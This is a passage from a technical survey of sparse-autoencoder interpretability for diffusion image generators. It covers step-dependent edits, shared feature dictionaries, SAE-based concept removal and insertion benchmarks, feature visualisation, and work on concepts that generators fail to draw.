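In the style experiment, the researchers chose the cartoon, beach and painting features by inspecting the middle-step SAE, then looked for features with similar labels at the other steps. Those labels are names of objects, so the early "cartoon" feature may not represent cartoons. Changing its strength didn't help. The experiment is good evidence that edits at the middle step can set a style without moving objects, but weaker evidence that early edits can't.

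### Information that goes around the edit

Tinaz and colleagues suspect that early edits needed such high strengths because later layers still receive the original information about where the object should go. That information reaches them through skip connections, which are shortcuts in the U-Net that bypass the edited bottleneck. Editing the skip connections too would test this explanation.

They suspect that the unprompted pass of classifier-free guidance, which the edit leaves unchanged, is also a cause. This explanation is less convincing, because guidance amplifies a change that affects only the prompted prediction.

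They expect diffusion transformers to solve the problem because these lack a U-Net's skip connections. But a transformer's residual stream also carries earlier information past each block, so what other blocks have written can still offset an edit to one block's update.

### The same shift in diffusion transformers

Experiments on transformers support the view that the prompt matters most at the start. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) trained transcoders on FLUX.1 schnell. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from that layer's input, so researchers can trace which earlier features drive a later one. The study traced 20 image features at each of four denoising steps. Text sources supplied 89.9% of the traced influence at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Some of this shift is inevitable, because the image part of the network starts with only noise.

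An intervention also gave this result: suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. This shows that by the last two steps the text features no longer affect whether there is a cat, though image features for cats could still affect how it looks.

The timing also depends on the model. FLUX.1 dev showed a similar shift, but in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text sources still supplied 36.1% of the influence at the last step tested. In PixArt, Huang and colleagues found that SAE features changed abruptly at the step where contours formed.

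### Telling the dictionary which step it is

Separate SAEs can't follow a feature from one step to another, because each has its own dictionary. Training one SAE on activations from every step solves that, but their typical size and range vary with the amount of noise. TIDE, the SAE that Huang and colleagues built for PixArt, corrects for this before encoding the activations x:

adjusted x = x × (1 + scale(t)) + shift(t)

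A small network calculates the scale and shift from the denoising step t. For example, if a channel's values are typically five times as large at one step as at another, the adjustment can bring them to the same range. The dictionary stays the same at every step.

On new images, this lowered the reconstruction error by 17% compared with an ordinary SAE, from 0.0123 to 0.0102. Huang and colleagues also measured how replacing activations with reconstructions affected the generated pictures. In their main comparison, FID rose from 7.30 to 7.93 with an ordinary SAE but only to 7.45 with TIDE. At the second-to-last layer, however, the ordinary SAE did better (7.34, compared with 7.64). Training took 40 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and each layer needs its own SAE.

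The adjustment can matter more elsewhere. When Mazur and colleagues removed a similar adjustment from their transcoders, the transcoders for the text part of FLUX had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. But both results concern reconstruction, and a feature's meaning can still change even when reconstruction is good.

### Separating what is new from what carries over

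Yeung and colleagues train an SAE on the whole course of denoising at once, so each feature has one strength for the entire process and a dictionary vector that can vary from step to step. Neighbouring steps are very similar, so an ordinary SAE would use much of its capacity to describe the same content repeatedly. In the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear prediction from the previous recorded step explains about 67% of the variance at later steps.

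Their residualised SAE keeps the activations a₀ from the first recorded step and replaces each later set with the part that the prediction misses:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Suppose one channel has the values 10, 8, 9.4 and 7.52 at successive steps, and each prediction is 0.8 times the previous value. The predictions for the last three values are 8, 6.4 and 7.52, so the SAE receives the first value, 10, followed by the prediction errors 0, 3 and 0. The 3 marks the step where new content entered. That content also raises the last original value, although nothing new entered at that step.

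Residualising ties features to particular moments. In the residualised SAE, 64% of features had at least three fifths of their effect at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% in an SAE trained on the original values. This measure uses the linear predictions, which favours the residualised version. Measuring simple differences between steps instead gave 59% and 37%.

A more independent test used pairs of prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a tiger. Yeung and colleagues started generating a picture from one prompt, switched to the other at one of four known steps, and compared the feature strengths with those from a run without a switch. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the step at which the switch happened, which guessing would get right 25% of the time.

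| Design | Same features at every step | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy with five features | Variance explained in the original activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each step, trained on residuals | No | 63% | 42% | 44% |
| One SAE for all steps | Yes | 35% | 32% | 53% |
| One SAE for the whole process, original values | Yes | 31% | 33% | 58% |
| Residualised SAE | Yes | 45% | 40% | 47% |

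The separate SAEs have an advantage because each of their features belongs to a known step. Among the designs whose features span all steps, the residualised SAE was the most accurate. Reading the timing from its five features that changed most, without a classifier, gave the right answer 60% of the time. The same method was no better than guessing for the SAE trained on the original values.

In a diffusion transformer, the residualised SAE used five features to identify when a switch happened 62% of the time, compared with 54% for an SAE like TIDE and 33% by chance. The two SAEs performed equally well once the researchers removed the overall size of the change, so the gap may partly reflect how much the features changed rather than which ones changed.

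Fitting the predictions took less than one GPU-hour. The bigger drawback is that the SAE describes the activations themselves less accurately, explaining 47% of the variance instead of 58%. It also needs all six recorded steps to calculate a feature's strength, so researchers can only read the features after the picture is finished. Researchers also can't tell what a feature means from its timing, and they could not use five features to identify what kind of edit a new prompt had made.

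### One dictionary for several blocks

*SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) extends the shared dictionary to four blocks of SDXL as well as all 50 steps. It divides each block's updates by their typical size, passes them through a small adapter for that block, and encodes them with one set of 10,240 features. A bias that depends on the step and the block adjusts how easily each feature activates.

The result has 28.1 million weights and leaves 40.0% of the variance unexplained, compared with 104.9 million and 49.2% for four separate SAEs. The variance figures are not directly comparable, because the separate SAEs ran on pictures made in one step without guidance. Removing the adapters made the dictionary's vectors much more redundant. Information about the step had a smaller effect on which features Lei and Yao selected for a concept. When they shifted the range of steps used for the selection,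 the overlap between the two sets of features was 0.735 with this information and 0.720 without it.

The overlap here is the IoU between sets of features, so for two sets of ten, 0.735 means they share eight or nine. The selection was less stable when the starting noise changed, with an overlap of 0.525 compared with 0.737 for the separate SAEs. Lei and Yao attribute this to random differences that build up over 50 steps, and they average over several starting points to compensate.

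### What remains after a concept is gone

With a shared dictionary, researchers can suppress a concept in several blocks throughout denoising. Lei and Yao select ten features per block by comparing prompts with and without the concept, then subtract those features from the block's output. On 142 prompts from a safety benchmark, a nudity detector flagged 59 of SDXL's original pictures. After the edit, it flagged one picture, which showed a bare foot.

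When Lei and Yao suppressed other concepts, such as a horse or a motorcycle, the model could draw something else in its place, such as a person, often with the original object's shape or position. They attribute this to the rough layout forming early and persisting, which agrees with Tinaz and colleagues' results. But the suppression also covers the early steps, so the layout must either depend partly on something other than the selected features or survive because the edit is too weak to remove it.

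Removing a green truck left its colour behind, and the colour spread into the background. This suggests that the model represents the truck and its colour at least partly separately. Other features combine several concepts. One was among the top ten features for cats, dogs and horses and was active on the body of each, so suppressing it to remove horses could also affect cats.

Styles were the hardest to remove. Increasing the number of suppressed features from 10 to 50 per block weakened styles such as watercolour and cyberpunk but didn't eliminate them. A style affects the whole picture, and the selection method excludes features that are active almost everywhere, so it may discard some of the features that contribute to the style. These observations about objects and styles come from example pictures, not counts, so it's unclear how often each problem occurs.

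### The same feature with different effects

An overlap of 0.735 between ranges of steps suggests that features are stable, while Tinaz and colleagues found that edits have very different effects at different steps. Both can be true, because a feature's identity is separate from its effect. Lei and Yao express the immediate effect of a small change as

effect = κ × σ × J × D

The feature's dictionary vector, D, is the same at every step. σ is the block's typical scale, and κ depends on the amount of noise. The Jacobian, J, describes how the rest of the network turns a small change in the block's output into a change in the predicted noise. J depends on the current picture and the step, so the same D can have a different effect each time. For example, adding D might shift an outline by 2 units and texture by 0.1 at an early step, but shift the outline by 0.1 and texture by 0.5 at a late step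 because J has changed.

The remaining steps then transform that effect further, so an early change has more steps in which to alter the picture than a late one. The formula is only approximate for large edits, but it explains why a feature that looks stable can move an object at one step and barely affect it at another.

The features are also less stable than one would expect from the figure of 0.735. In one block, the overlap between a concept's top five features and its top five at the first step fell from 0.746 to 0.485 during denoising. For concepts such as trains and horses, features in an early block faded as others in a later block became active. So different features can represent the same concept at different steps, which is the splitting that *TA-SAE* describes.

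The design of the SAE also affects how much concepts appear to change. Training separate SAEs for different steps exaggerates change, because even two SAEs trained on the same activations find partly different features. Sharing one SAE across steps can hide change. For example, one version of TIDE penalises differences between neighbouring steps, which encourages stability whether or not the network's own concepts are stable.

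*TA-SAE* offers a compromise in which a single dictionary gives each feature a learned persistence coefficient. Features with high persistence have to stay stable between neighbouring steps, while the others can be active briefly. In layer 18 of FLUX.1 dev, this reduced absorption and splitting without worsening the usual measures of SAE quality. One could test directly how a feature's effect changes by adding the same vector at the same strength at one step at a time and comparing the finished pictures.

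## Removing and inserting a named concept

If an SAE feature represents frogs, turning it off should remove the frog from a picture and change little else, and turning it on should add a frog to a picture without one. As with GAN units, passing one test is not enough, since turning off a feature could remove the frog by disrupting whatever is in that part of the picture. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, ran both tests on the same features and found that many pass only one.

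### From a name to its features

Baker distinguishes searching for a name that fits a given feature, as most labelling methods do, from searching for features that match a given name, such as "frog", as D-Scope does.

Anyone who wants to remove a concept from a model has to start with its name and find the matching features, which is harder than starting with features and naming them. People naming features can skip the unclear ones, but a search for a particular concept, such as frogs, may show that the SAE has no feature for it or spreads it over several. They also have to decide how many features to change and how strongly, and generate new pictures to test each combination.

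### How SAeUron suppresses a concept

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained two SAEs on all 50 denoising steps of a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for objects and one for styles. Each has 20,480 features. To remove a concept, they follow these steps:

1. Generate pictures with and without the concept, and record each feature's average strength at every denoising step.
2. Score each feature as in RIEBench, by its share of the total activation in pictures with the concept minus its share in the other pictures.
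3. Keep the features with the highest scores. This left one feature per style and 1.9 per object on average.
4. During generation, find the positions where a selected feature is stronger than its overall average, and replace its strength f there:

new strength = γ × μ × f

Here μ is the feature's average strength in pictures of the concept, and γ is a negative number. If f = 2, μ = 0.5 and γ = −10, the new strength is −10, so the model subtracts ten times the feature's vector instead of adding two times the vector.

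This is much stronger than turning the feature off, which would set its strength to 0. Cywiński and Deja used γ = −1 for every style, but tuned γ separately for each object and went as low as −30 for cats and frogs. Setting the strength to 0 would be enough if one feature carried all the information about frogs. A large negative value may also cancel information about frogs that other features carry.

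### Removal with and without features

Cywiński and Deja tested SAeUron on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles. Classifiers check whether the target concept is gone and whether the other objects and styles are still recognisable. The table compares SAeUron with two methods that change the model's weights instead of using an SAE. SalUn retrains only the weights most relevant to the concept, and ESD fine-tunes the model to steer away from it.

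| Task and method | Target removed | Others of the same kind kept | Other kind kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, SAeUron | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Styles, SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Styles, ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| Objects, SAeUron | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |
| Objects, SalUn | 86.9% | 96.4% | 99.6% |
| Objects, ESD | 92.2% | 55.8% | 44.2% |

SAeUron has the best balance for styles, but SalUn beats it on all three measures for objects. Since SalUn removes objects well without identifying any features, a good removal score is weak evidence that a feature represents the object. SAeUron's advantage is that researchers can inspect the features before changing them. It can also remove many concepts with the same SAEs, while the competing methods train a separate model for each concept.

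However, the SAE must have learned the concept. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half of the styles, it removed 99.8% of those styles but only 51.0% of the others. Training the two SAEs took about 28 and 59 hours on a single GPU, and using them slows generation by about 10%.

They also tried inserting styles. Starting from an empty prompt, they strengthened a style's features and got pictures in that style. They gave examples but no success rate, and they did not run an equivalent test for objects.

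### Features that find a concept but control it badly

In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tried to remove horses with SAeUron. Weak suppression left the horse in place, and strong suppression caused severe visual flaws. They found that strong suppression pushes activations outside the range the model normally produces.

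Their alternative uses the features only as detectors. It marks the positions where a horse feature is stronger than average, then replaces the activations there with activations from random unmarked positions in the same picture. This method scored up to 95.33% on average on UnlearnCanvas, 3.82 percentage points above the best earlier SAE method for objects, and it has no strength setting to tune. The result is good evidence that the features locate horses, but no evidence that their dictionary vectors produce them, because the method never uses those vectors to change the picture.

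Related concepts can also share features. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, found that removing "dogs in cartoon style" with SAeUron also damaged "flowers in cartoon style". They therefore train the SAE to give similar features to pictures with the same label and different features to pictures with different labels. *SAEmnesia* (2025) assigns each labelled concept its own feature. Both methods are meant to make removal cleaner, but because the labels help shape the dictionary, it is weaker evidence of how the generator itself separates concepts.

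### Learning which feature matches a label

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, use labels only after training the SAE. For each concept, such as "smiling", they learn a table W that converts feature strengths into a change to the U-Net's bottleneck. Training adjusts W so that the edited picture matches the concept according to CLIP but otherwise stays close to the original. The feature with the largest weights in W becomes the concept's feature, and the edit is

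change = α × (the feature's weights in W) × (the feature's current strength)

This edit takes its direction from W, not from the SAE's dictionary. A successful edit therefore shows that the feature is active in useful places, but not that its dictionary vector represents "smiling".

To measure the edits, He and colleagues introduced the editing precision ratio:

editing precision ratio = (average change in the target's classifier score) / (average change in the other scores)

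CASL edited one feature in tests on 32 celebrity photographs per attribute and achieved a ratio of 4.47 for smiling, compared with 3.36 for the best of five other editing methods. It also had the highest ratio for the other four attributes, but by small margins, such as 1.06 to 1.04 for big noses.

The ratio doesn't measure the size of the edit, so changes of 3 and 1 score the same as changes of 0.03 and 0.01. It also doesn't measure the sign, so an edit that makes a face smile less can score as well as one that makes it smile more.

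A classifier that used only the top feature recognised smiling faces with 67.1% accuracy, while one that used the top 16 reached 99.3%. But edits to more than one feature were less precise. Information about smiling is therefore spread over many features, some of which also affect other attributes.

CASL's SAE took about six hours to train on one GPU, and learning W takes minutes per concept.

### The same features in both tests

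ESSI is Baker's attempt to make the search cheap. It uses the SAEs that Surkov and colleagues trained for SDXL Turbo, mainly the one for the block down.2.1:

1. Generate 25 pictures of each object in one denoising step, and outline the object with a segmentation model.
2. Rank the features with SAeUron's score, but count only activations inside the outlines.
3. Find the smallest number of top features with which a simple classifier can tell positions inside the outline from those outside. It has to reach 95% of the accuracy it gets with all the features.
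4. Apply the removal to stored activations, and choose the weakest strength at which a second classifier still detects the object in at most 5% of the positions where it did before.
5. Choose the insertion strength in a similar way, by adding the features' dictionary vectors inside the outline of a different object.

Baker compared ESSI with four other ways of choosing features, including SAeUron and CASL, on the 20 objects in UnlearnCanvas. The "tuned" rows use strengths chosen by generating pictures and checking how well the removal worked.

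| Method | Target removed | Other objects kept | Editing precision ratio for insertion | Trillions of operations per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, tuned | 93.7% | 98.3% | 2.48 | 250,000 |
| ESSI, tuned | 82.7% | 99.5% | 2.64 | 30,600 |
| ESSI, automatic | 67.6% | 99.0% | 1.99 | 28 |
| CASL, tuned | 19.1% | 81.2% | 0.51 | 78,600 |

SAeUron needs a lot of computation because its search tries 56 combinations of feature count and strength on 980 prompts. ESSI's automatic version needs about 9,000 times fewer operations, but the tuned version, which has ESSI's best scores, needs only eight times fewer. The search also partly explains SAeUron's lead in removal, because it selects features by how well they remove the object from pictures much like the test pictures.

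CASL's poor result may not apply elsewhere, because He and colleagues developed it for narrower sets of pictures, such as faces, and for models with many denoising steps. Baker also had to guess some of the training settings. CASL multiplies its edit by the feature's current strength, so it can't add anything where the feature is inactive. This probably explains why its insertions had no effect for 13 of the 20 objects.

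Results differ widely between objects, which can't be seen from the averages. The figures below are for tuned ESSI. The removal score is the mean of the first two measures in the table above, so 0.5 means that the object stayed and nothing else changed.

| Object | Removal score | Editing precision ratio for insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.99 | 5.35 |
| Cats | 1.00 | 4.13 |
| Frogs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
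| Rabbits | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Jellyfish | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Humans | 0.51 | 2.60 |

The features for dogs and cats pass both tests. The frog features remove frogs perfectly, but inserting them changes the classifier's score for frogs no more than its scores for other objects. A better search of the dictionary is unlikely to help, because SAeUron and the two other methods that choose features from it got the same scores for frogs. The features may encode something necessary but not sufficient for generating a frog, or the rest may have to come from other blocks.

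Humans show the opposite pattern. Inserting ESSI's features affects the score for humans, but suppressing them leaves nearly everyone in the picture. SAeUron's search found features that removed people much better (0.87) but inserted them less precisely (1.18), so the best features for removing people are not the best for adding them. Other features, later blocks or the prompt can restore an object after an edit. This may also be why object deletion often failed in RIEBench and why some objects in GANs were hard to remove.

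Baker's insertion test used only 19 pictures per object, all from one random seed. A high ratio also doesn't prove that the object is visible, so counting successful insertions would be a better test.

### Training the change into the weights

Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, use an SAE to work out the desired change, then train the generator to make that change without the SAE. They score the features in four blocks and select the block with the highest-scoring feature. In that block, they suppress every feature with at least a fifth of the top score. The resulting activations are the training target for the block when the prompt contains the concept, and the block's original output is the target for other prompts. *PEAK* (2026) also uses a fixed SAE to guide changes to a diffusion model's weights.

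Xiahou and colleagues compared methods for removing nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. ConceptPrune disables neurons linked to the concept, and UCE recalculates the weights that connect the prompt to the image. Each cell gives the average share of pictures without the concept, followed by FID, which here measures how much the removal changed pictures of other things (lower is better).

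| Method | SDXL Turbo, one step | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Acupuncturist | 80.0%, 29.8 | 89.2%, 43.4 | 95.4%, 82.3 |
| SAeUron | 43.7%, 27.9 | 42.1%, 47.4 | 97.4%, 266.8 |
| ConceptPrune | 38.8%, 27.3 | 77.9%, 197.3 | 51.3%, 81.1 |
| UCE | 41.5%, 21.2 | 45.0%, 96.7 | 66.2%, 65.1 |
| ESD | 17.2%, 0.6 | 41.6%, 81.0 | 73.3%, 87.0 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Acupuncturist used SAeUron's own SAEs and removed nearly as much with far less damage, so the quality of the dictionary can't explain the difference there. Concept Acupuncturist may do better partly because it also trains the block to keep its original output for other prompts. But the researchers ran all the competing methods themselves, and SAeUron's results depend heavily on tuning.

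Concepts with more features were harder to remove. On SDXL Turbo, nudity and Van Gogh's style had two features each, churches had eight and parachutes nine. Suppressing one feature was enough to remove nudity, but suppressing any one of the top five church features did not remove the church, perhaps because spires and walls have separate features. In one-step generation, the method removed only 45.6% of parachutes, and scraps of fabric sometimes remained, much as a truck's colour remained after the truck was removed in the SharedSAE experiments. Suppressing nudity also sometimes removed the whole person from the image.

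Fine-tuning takes about 11 minutes on one GPU, or just over two minutes with faster arithmetic. These times exclude training the SAEs, which were already public. The edited model runs at its normal speed, whereas SAeUron slowed four-step generation by 73% in the same study. Prompts written to bring back an erased concept sometimes succeeded against every method tested.

### When the classifier misjudges the picture

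All these removal scores depend on a classifier, which can be wrong in either direction. Xiahou and colleagues' classifier labelled 57.7% of the unedited SDXL Turbo's one-step pictures for Van Gogh prompts as lacking the style. A method could therefore score above 50% without removing anything. In four-step generation, ESD appeared to remove 82.8% of parachutes, but the pictures had turned into dense, cartoonish abstractions.

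UnlearnCanvas's object classifier always outputs one of 20 objects, even when the picture shows none of them. Cywiński and Deja found that its output becomes largely random when an object disappears and nothing replaces it. If the classifier happens to output the removed object, the benchmark counts a successful removal as a failure.

A classifier may also fail on pictures from a different generator. Baker tested UnlearnCanvas's style classifier, which had been trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures, on 100 pictures from SDXL Turbo. It was right 6% of the time, and retraining it on SDXL Turbo's pictures raised this to 96%. With the original classifier, even an edit that changed nothing would have seemed to remove almost every style.

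Xiahou and colleagues propose also checking the generator's internal activations. One of their measures compares the 20 strongest SAE features before and after an edit. These features should change for prompts that contain the concept and stay the same for other prompts. Concept Acupuncturist averaged 0.90 out of 1 on this measure, and the best competing method averaged 0.76. The measure avoids the classifier's errors, but the researchers acknowledge that it favours Concept Acupuncturist, which used the same SAE features as training targets.

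## Showing what a generator's features do and what it leaves out

Researchers can visualise a classifier's unit by optimising its input, because the input is a picture. A text-to-image model instead takes noise, a prompt and the denoising step number. Optimising the starting noise to activate a feature would at best produce different noise, which nobody could interpret. Most other methods therefore show pictures in which the feature is active, or how the feature changes them. One recent method optimises the image partway through denoising.

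### Viewing a feature and switching it on

The simplest display is a heat map. Surkov and colleagues enlarge a feature's activation map and lay it over the finished picture. Beside it they show other pictures that activate the feature strongly, ranked by its average strength over all positions. Mazur and colleagues rank prompts for FLUX by the feature's strongest single position, and the choice of ranking can change which examples people see. On a 16 by 16 grid, a feature with strength 10 at four positions averages 0.16, while one with strength 1 at half the positions averages 0.5. Ranking by the average therefore tends to place pictures higher when the concept fills the frame, and can leave out a small but unmistakable example.

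A heat map shows where a feature is active but not what it contributes there. Surkov and colleagues therefore strengthen or weaken the feature wherever it is already active:

new update = old update + β × S × f

S is the feature's current strength at a position, and f is its dictionary vector. Setting β = −1 removes the feature. The paper's pictures use β = −6 and β = 6, so the "weakened" version sets the feature to −5 times its original strength, a much larger change than removing it. Several features in the style block, up.0.1, had opposite effects in the two directions. One made things bluer when weakened and more orange when strengthened.

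To isolate a feature, they switch off the block's other features and run the model with an empty prompt:

new update = γ × k × μ × f

Here μ is the feature's average strength when active, k is the number of features the SAE normally keeps active, and γ adjusts the overall strength. With k = 10, μ = 2 and γ = 1, the feature gets a strength of 20, to make up for the missing features.

Comparing these displays can correct a first impression. In the picture of the sloth professor, one feature of down.2.1 was active on the tuxedo, but the other displays suggested that it represents costumed characters in a festive scene. Some of what appears does not come from the feature, because the rest of the network still runs. With an empty prompt and the same random seed, the unaltered model draws something like a green and brown nature painting.

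Features that depend on other blocks are hard to show in isolation. For up.0.0, the detail block, the empty-prompt pictures were abstract and hard to interpret. But most of the block's top images were clear, and six of the nine features shown had the expected effect in the original picture. An unreadable empty-prompt picture is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no meaning.

### Optimising the image partway through

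Switching a feature on shows its effect on the picture, which may differ from what makes the feature active. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) look for the cause by adapting gradient ascent to a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5:

1. Find up to three denoising steps at which the feature is most often among the 20 strongest.
2. Generate a starting picture with the feature strengthened, and encode it as a latent.
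3. Add the amount of noise that the U-Net expects at the chosen step, and measure the feature's activation.
4. Adjust the latent to raise the activation, and repeat from step 3 with fresh noise. After 100 rounds, decode the latent into a picture.

Step 3 uses the formula

noisy latent = √ᾱ × latent + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

where ᾱ depends on the denoising step. At ᾱ = 0.25, the U-Net receives half the latent plus 0.87 times the noise. In practice, adding noise improved some visualisations and spoiled others, so the researchers tried both versions and kept the better one. Without noise, the U-Net processes a clean image at a step where it normally receives a noisy one.

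The starting picture mattered more, because every channel and feature in the comparison ended in high-frequency noise without it. When the picture was used, SAE features gave clearer results than single channels. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, while SAE features produced human figures, roses and cables.

The most informative case was a feature whose images showed strokes running from top left to bottom right. Its top examples varied so much in content that the shared diagonal was hard to notice. Switching the feature on produced no clear diagonal either, so the strokes probably didn't come from the starting picture.

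These images have the same weakness as a classifier's optimised images. They drove the diagonal feature to between 7 and 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4, and the network may process such extreme inputs differently. The evidence is also limited to examples from one layer, judged by eye. An experiment like Borowski and colleagues' could test whether the images help people predict when a feature will be active.

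### Answers instead of pictures

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) interpret activations with text instead of a picture. They train a language model to read a layer's activations in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and answer questions about the image that Stable Diffusion will eventually produce. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, a user might ask what colour the letter will be, which the prompt doesn't specify.

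At step 6 of 28, this system answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model that looked at the picture decoded at the same step. Its accuracy was low when the researchers withheld the activations or swapped them between pictures, so it wasn't just guessing from the questions. But the system had trained on about 2.5 million questions about such activations, while the vision-language model had no special training on half-finished pictures. The comparison may therefore exaggerate how much more information the activations contain than the decoded picture.

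The system could answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint early, and its answers about colours, textures and clothing improved later. This agrees with the experiments on when edits work. However, the system describes a whole layer and can't show what one feature does.

Yamamoto and colleagues also used the system to steer the generator. They trained a small adjustment to the generator's weights that made the system more likely to give a chosen answer. Across eight attributes, this succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 57% for the existing method Concept Sliders under the same limit on how much the pictures could change. So the system picks up information that affects the picture.

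### Searching for text that excites a language model

A language model's input is easy to read but hard to optimise. It consists of tokens, which are pieces of text, and there is no slightly altered version of "dog" that is a little closer to "cat". Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore use gradients only to suggest replacements. They start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens and repeatedly try replacing one token at a time. After each round, they keep the best prompt for each of eight values of λ:

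score = activation − λ × (average cross-entropy)

Cross-entropy measures how improbable the text is under a language model. A small λ allows gibberish that strongly activates the neuron, and raising λ favours more natural text.

One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." The search found that it responds even more strongly to combinations of them, and also to the misspelling "exmaple", which would take a very large collection of text to find. But the search can miss the many unrelated prompts that activate the neuron more weakly. The search is also unreliable. Over 60 runs, the highest activation it found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

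The search's advantage over real text comes mainly from unusual inputs. For random directions in activation space, the search reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens. When Thompson and colleagues accepted only reasonably natural prompts, the scan did slightly better. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) extended the search to 205 SAE features and had a second language model suggest more fluent wording during the search. They thought the original search's text wasn't fluent enough for practical safety work, and their changes improved the balance between fluency and activation.

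### Drawing the features of an image encoder

Image generators can also illustrate the features of networks that don't generate images. *DEXTER* (2025) learns a prompt for Stable Diffusion so that the resulting picture strongly activates chosen units of a classifier. This is activation maximisation with a generator as the prior, so some details of the picture may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

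Gu and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from a real photograph and comparing reconstructions with and without a change to one feature. Anything the decoder adds regardless of the feature should appear in both. Their method, RecSAEI, has four steps:

1. Encode a photograph with DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, and use an SAE to find the features in each patch.
2. Choose a feature, and select the patches that together contain at least 80% of its activation.
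3. Change the vector of each selected patch: new vector = old vector + (γ − 1) × z × w.
4. Pass all the patches through the encoder's last layer, then through a decoder trained to turn patch vectors back into pictures.

In step 3, z is the feature's current strength and w is its dictionary vector. At γ = 0 the feature disappears, and at γ = 4 it becomes four times as strong. The top images for one feature suggested that it represented pale tail feathers, but it could also have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. Strengthening the feature brightened the tail towards white, which suggested that it represented the tail's colour.

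The table shows how much such edits help in Gu and colleagues' prediction test, where the vision-language model GPT-5.6-Terra picks which of two similar photographs activates a feature more. Each result is based on 5,000 pairs.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds), DINOv3 | Cars, DINOv3 | ImageNet, DINOv3 | ImageNet, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
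| Top images and edits | 68.2% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 72.3% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% | 73.5% |
| All three | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% | 73.9% |

Low-activation images helped more than edits for every combination of dataset and encoder, and they need no decoder. Adding edits usually raised the score by another point or two. With 5,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

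On ImageNet with DINOv3, edits lowered accuracy. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broader categories make the task easier, which could explain why edits didn't help much, but not why they lowered accuracy.

This may be because many of the edited pictures don't show the intended change. In another test, they fed the pictures back into the encoder, and the chosen feature had changed in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases, where chance would give about 50%.

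The figure was 87.0% for features of the vector that summarises the whole image. The decoder can't use that vector directly, so the researchers trace each of its features back to the patch features that influence it and change those together.

The edits also helped more when shown as images than when summarised in words. In a smaller test on 200 bird features, adding them to the top- and low-activation images raised accuracy from 69.4% to 72.9%. When GPT-5.6-Terra first had to summarise the same evidence in one sentence, accuracy stayed at about 67%.

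### Objects that a GAN never draws

All these methods examine features that exist, so they can't reveal a concept a generator never learned. Researchers look for such gaps by comparing real and generated pictures.

*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu et al., 2019) ran a segmentation model on 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 training photographs, and measured the area covered by each of 336 kinds of object. The GANs it tested generate random scenes without a prompt, so the two sets of areas should match. A Progressive GAN trained on churches generated too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms generated too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

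To summarise all the differences, they use the formula behind FID, with object areas in place of a classifier's activations:

distance = ‖μ_g − μ_t‖² + Tr(Σ_g + Σ_t − 2(Σ_gΣ_t)^½)

Here μ holds the average area of each kind of object, Σ describes how the areas vary together, and g and t stand for generated and training pictures. For a single kind of object, the distance is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose beds have an average area of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 in training pictures, but 7 and 4 in generated pictures. The distance for beds is then 3² + 1² = 10.

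For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for a GAN called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms were 5.57 apart, so sampling error alone doesn't explain even StyleGAN's distance.

A shortage of people in the generated images could mean that the generator leaves them out, or that it draws them too badly for the segmentation model to recognise. To find out which, Bau and colleagues took photographs of people and searched for the closest picture the generator could make. Searching for the right random input failed because the generator has too many layers, so they searched for the right activations in an early layer and used the later layers to produce the picture.

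This makes the search easier, and a failure is just as informative because the later layers can produce everything the whole generator can. If they can't reproduce a person, neither can the generator. On the generator's own pictures, where a perfect match exists, the search was over 99% accurate. On real photographs, large human figures and fences vanished from the reconstructions.

The search doesn't try every possible activation, so it provides strong evidence, but not proof, that the generator omits these objects. Rarity alone doesn't explain the omissions. People are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the GAN left people out, and the researchers could not say why.

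### Concepts that diffusion models suppress or exaggerate

A fixed list of 336 objects would not reveal that a model struggles with blank paper. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* replaces the list with 32,000 features from an archetypal SAE trained on DINOv2. The researchers took 10,000 images with captions from LAION-5B, the collection used to train the generators, and gave the captions to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky. They then scored each feature:

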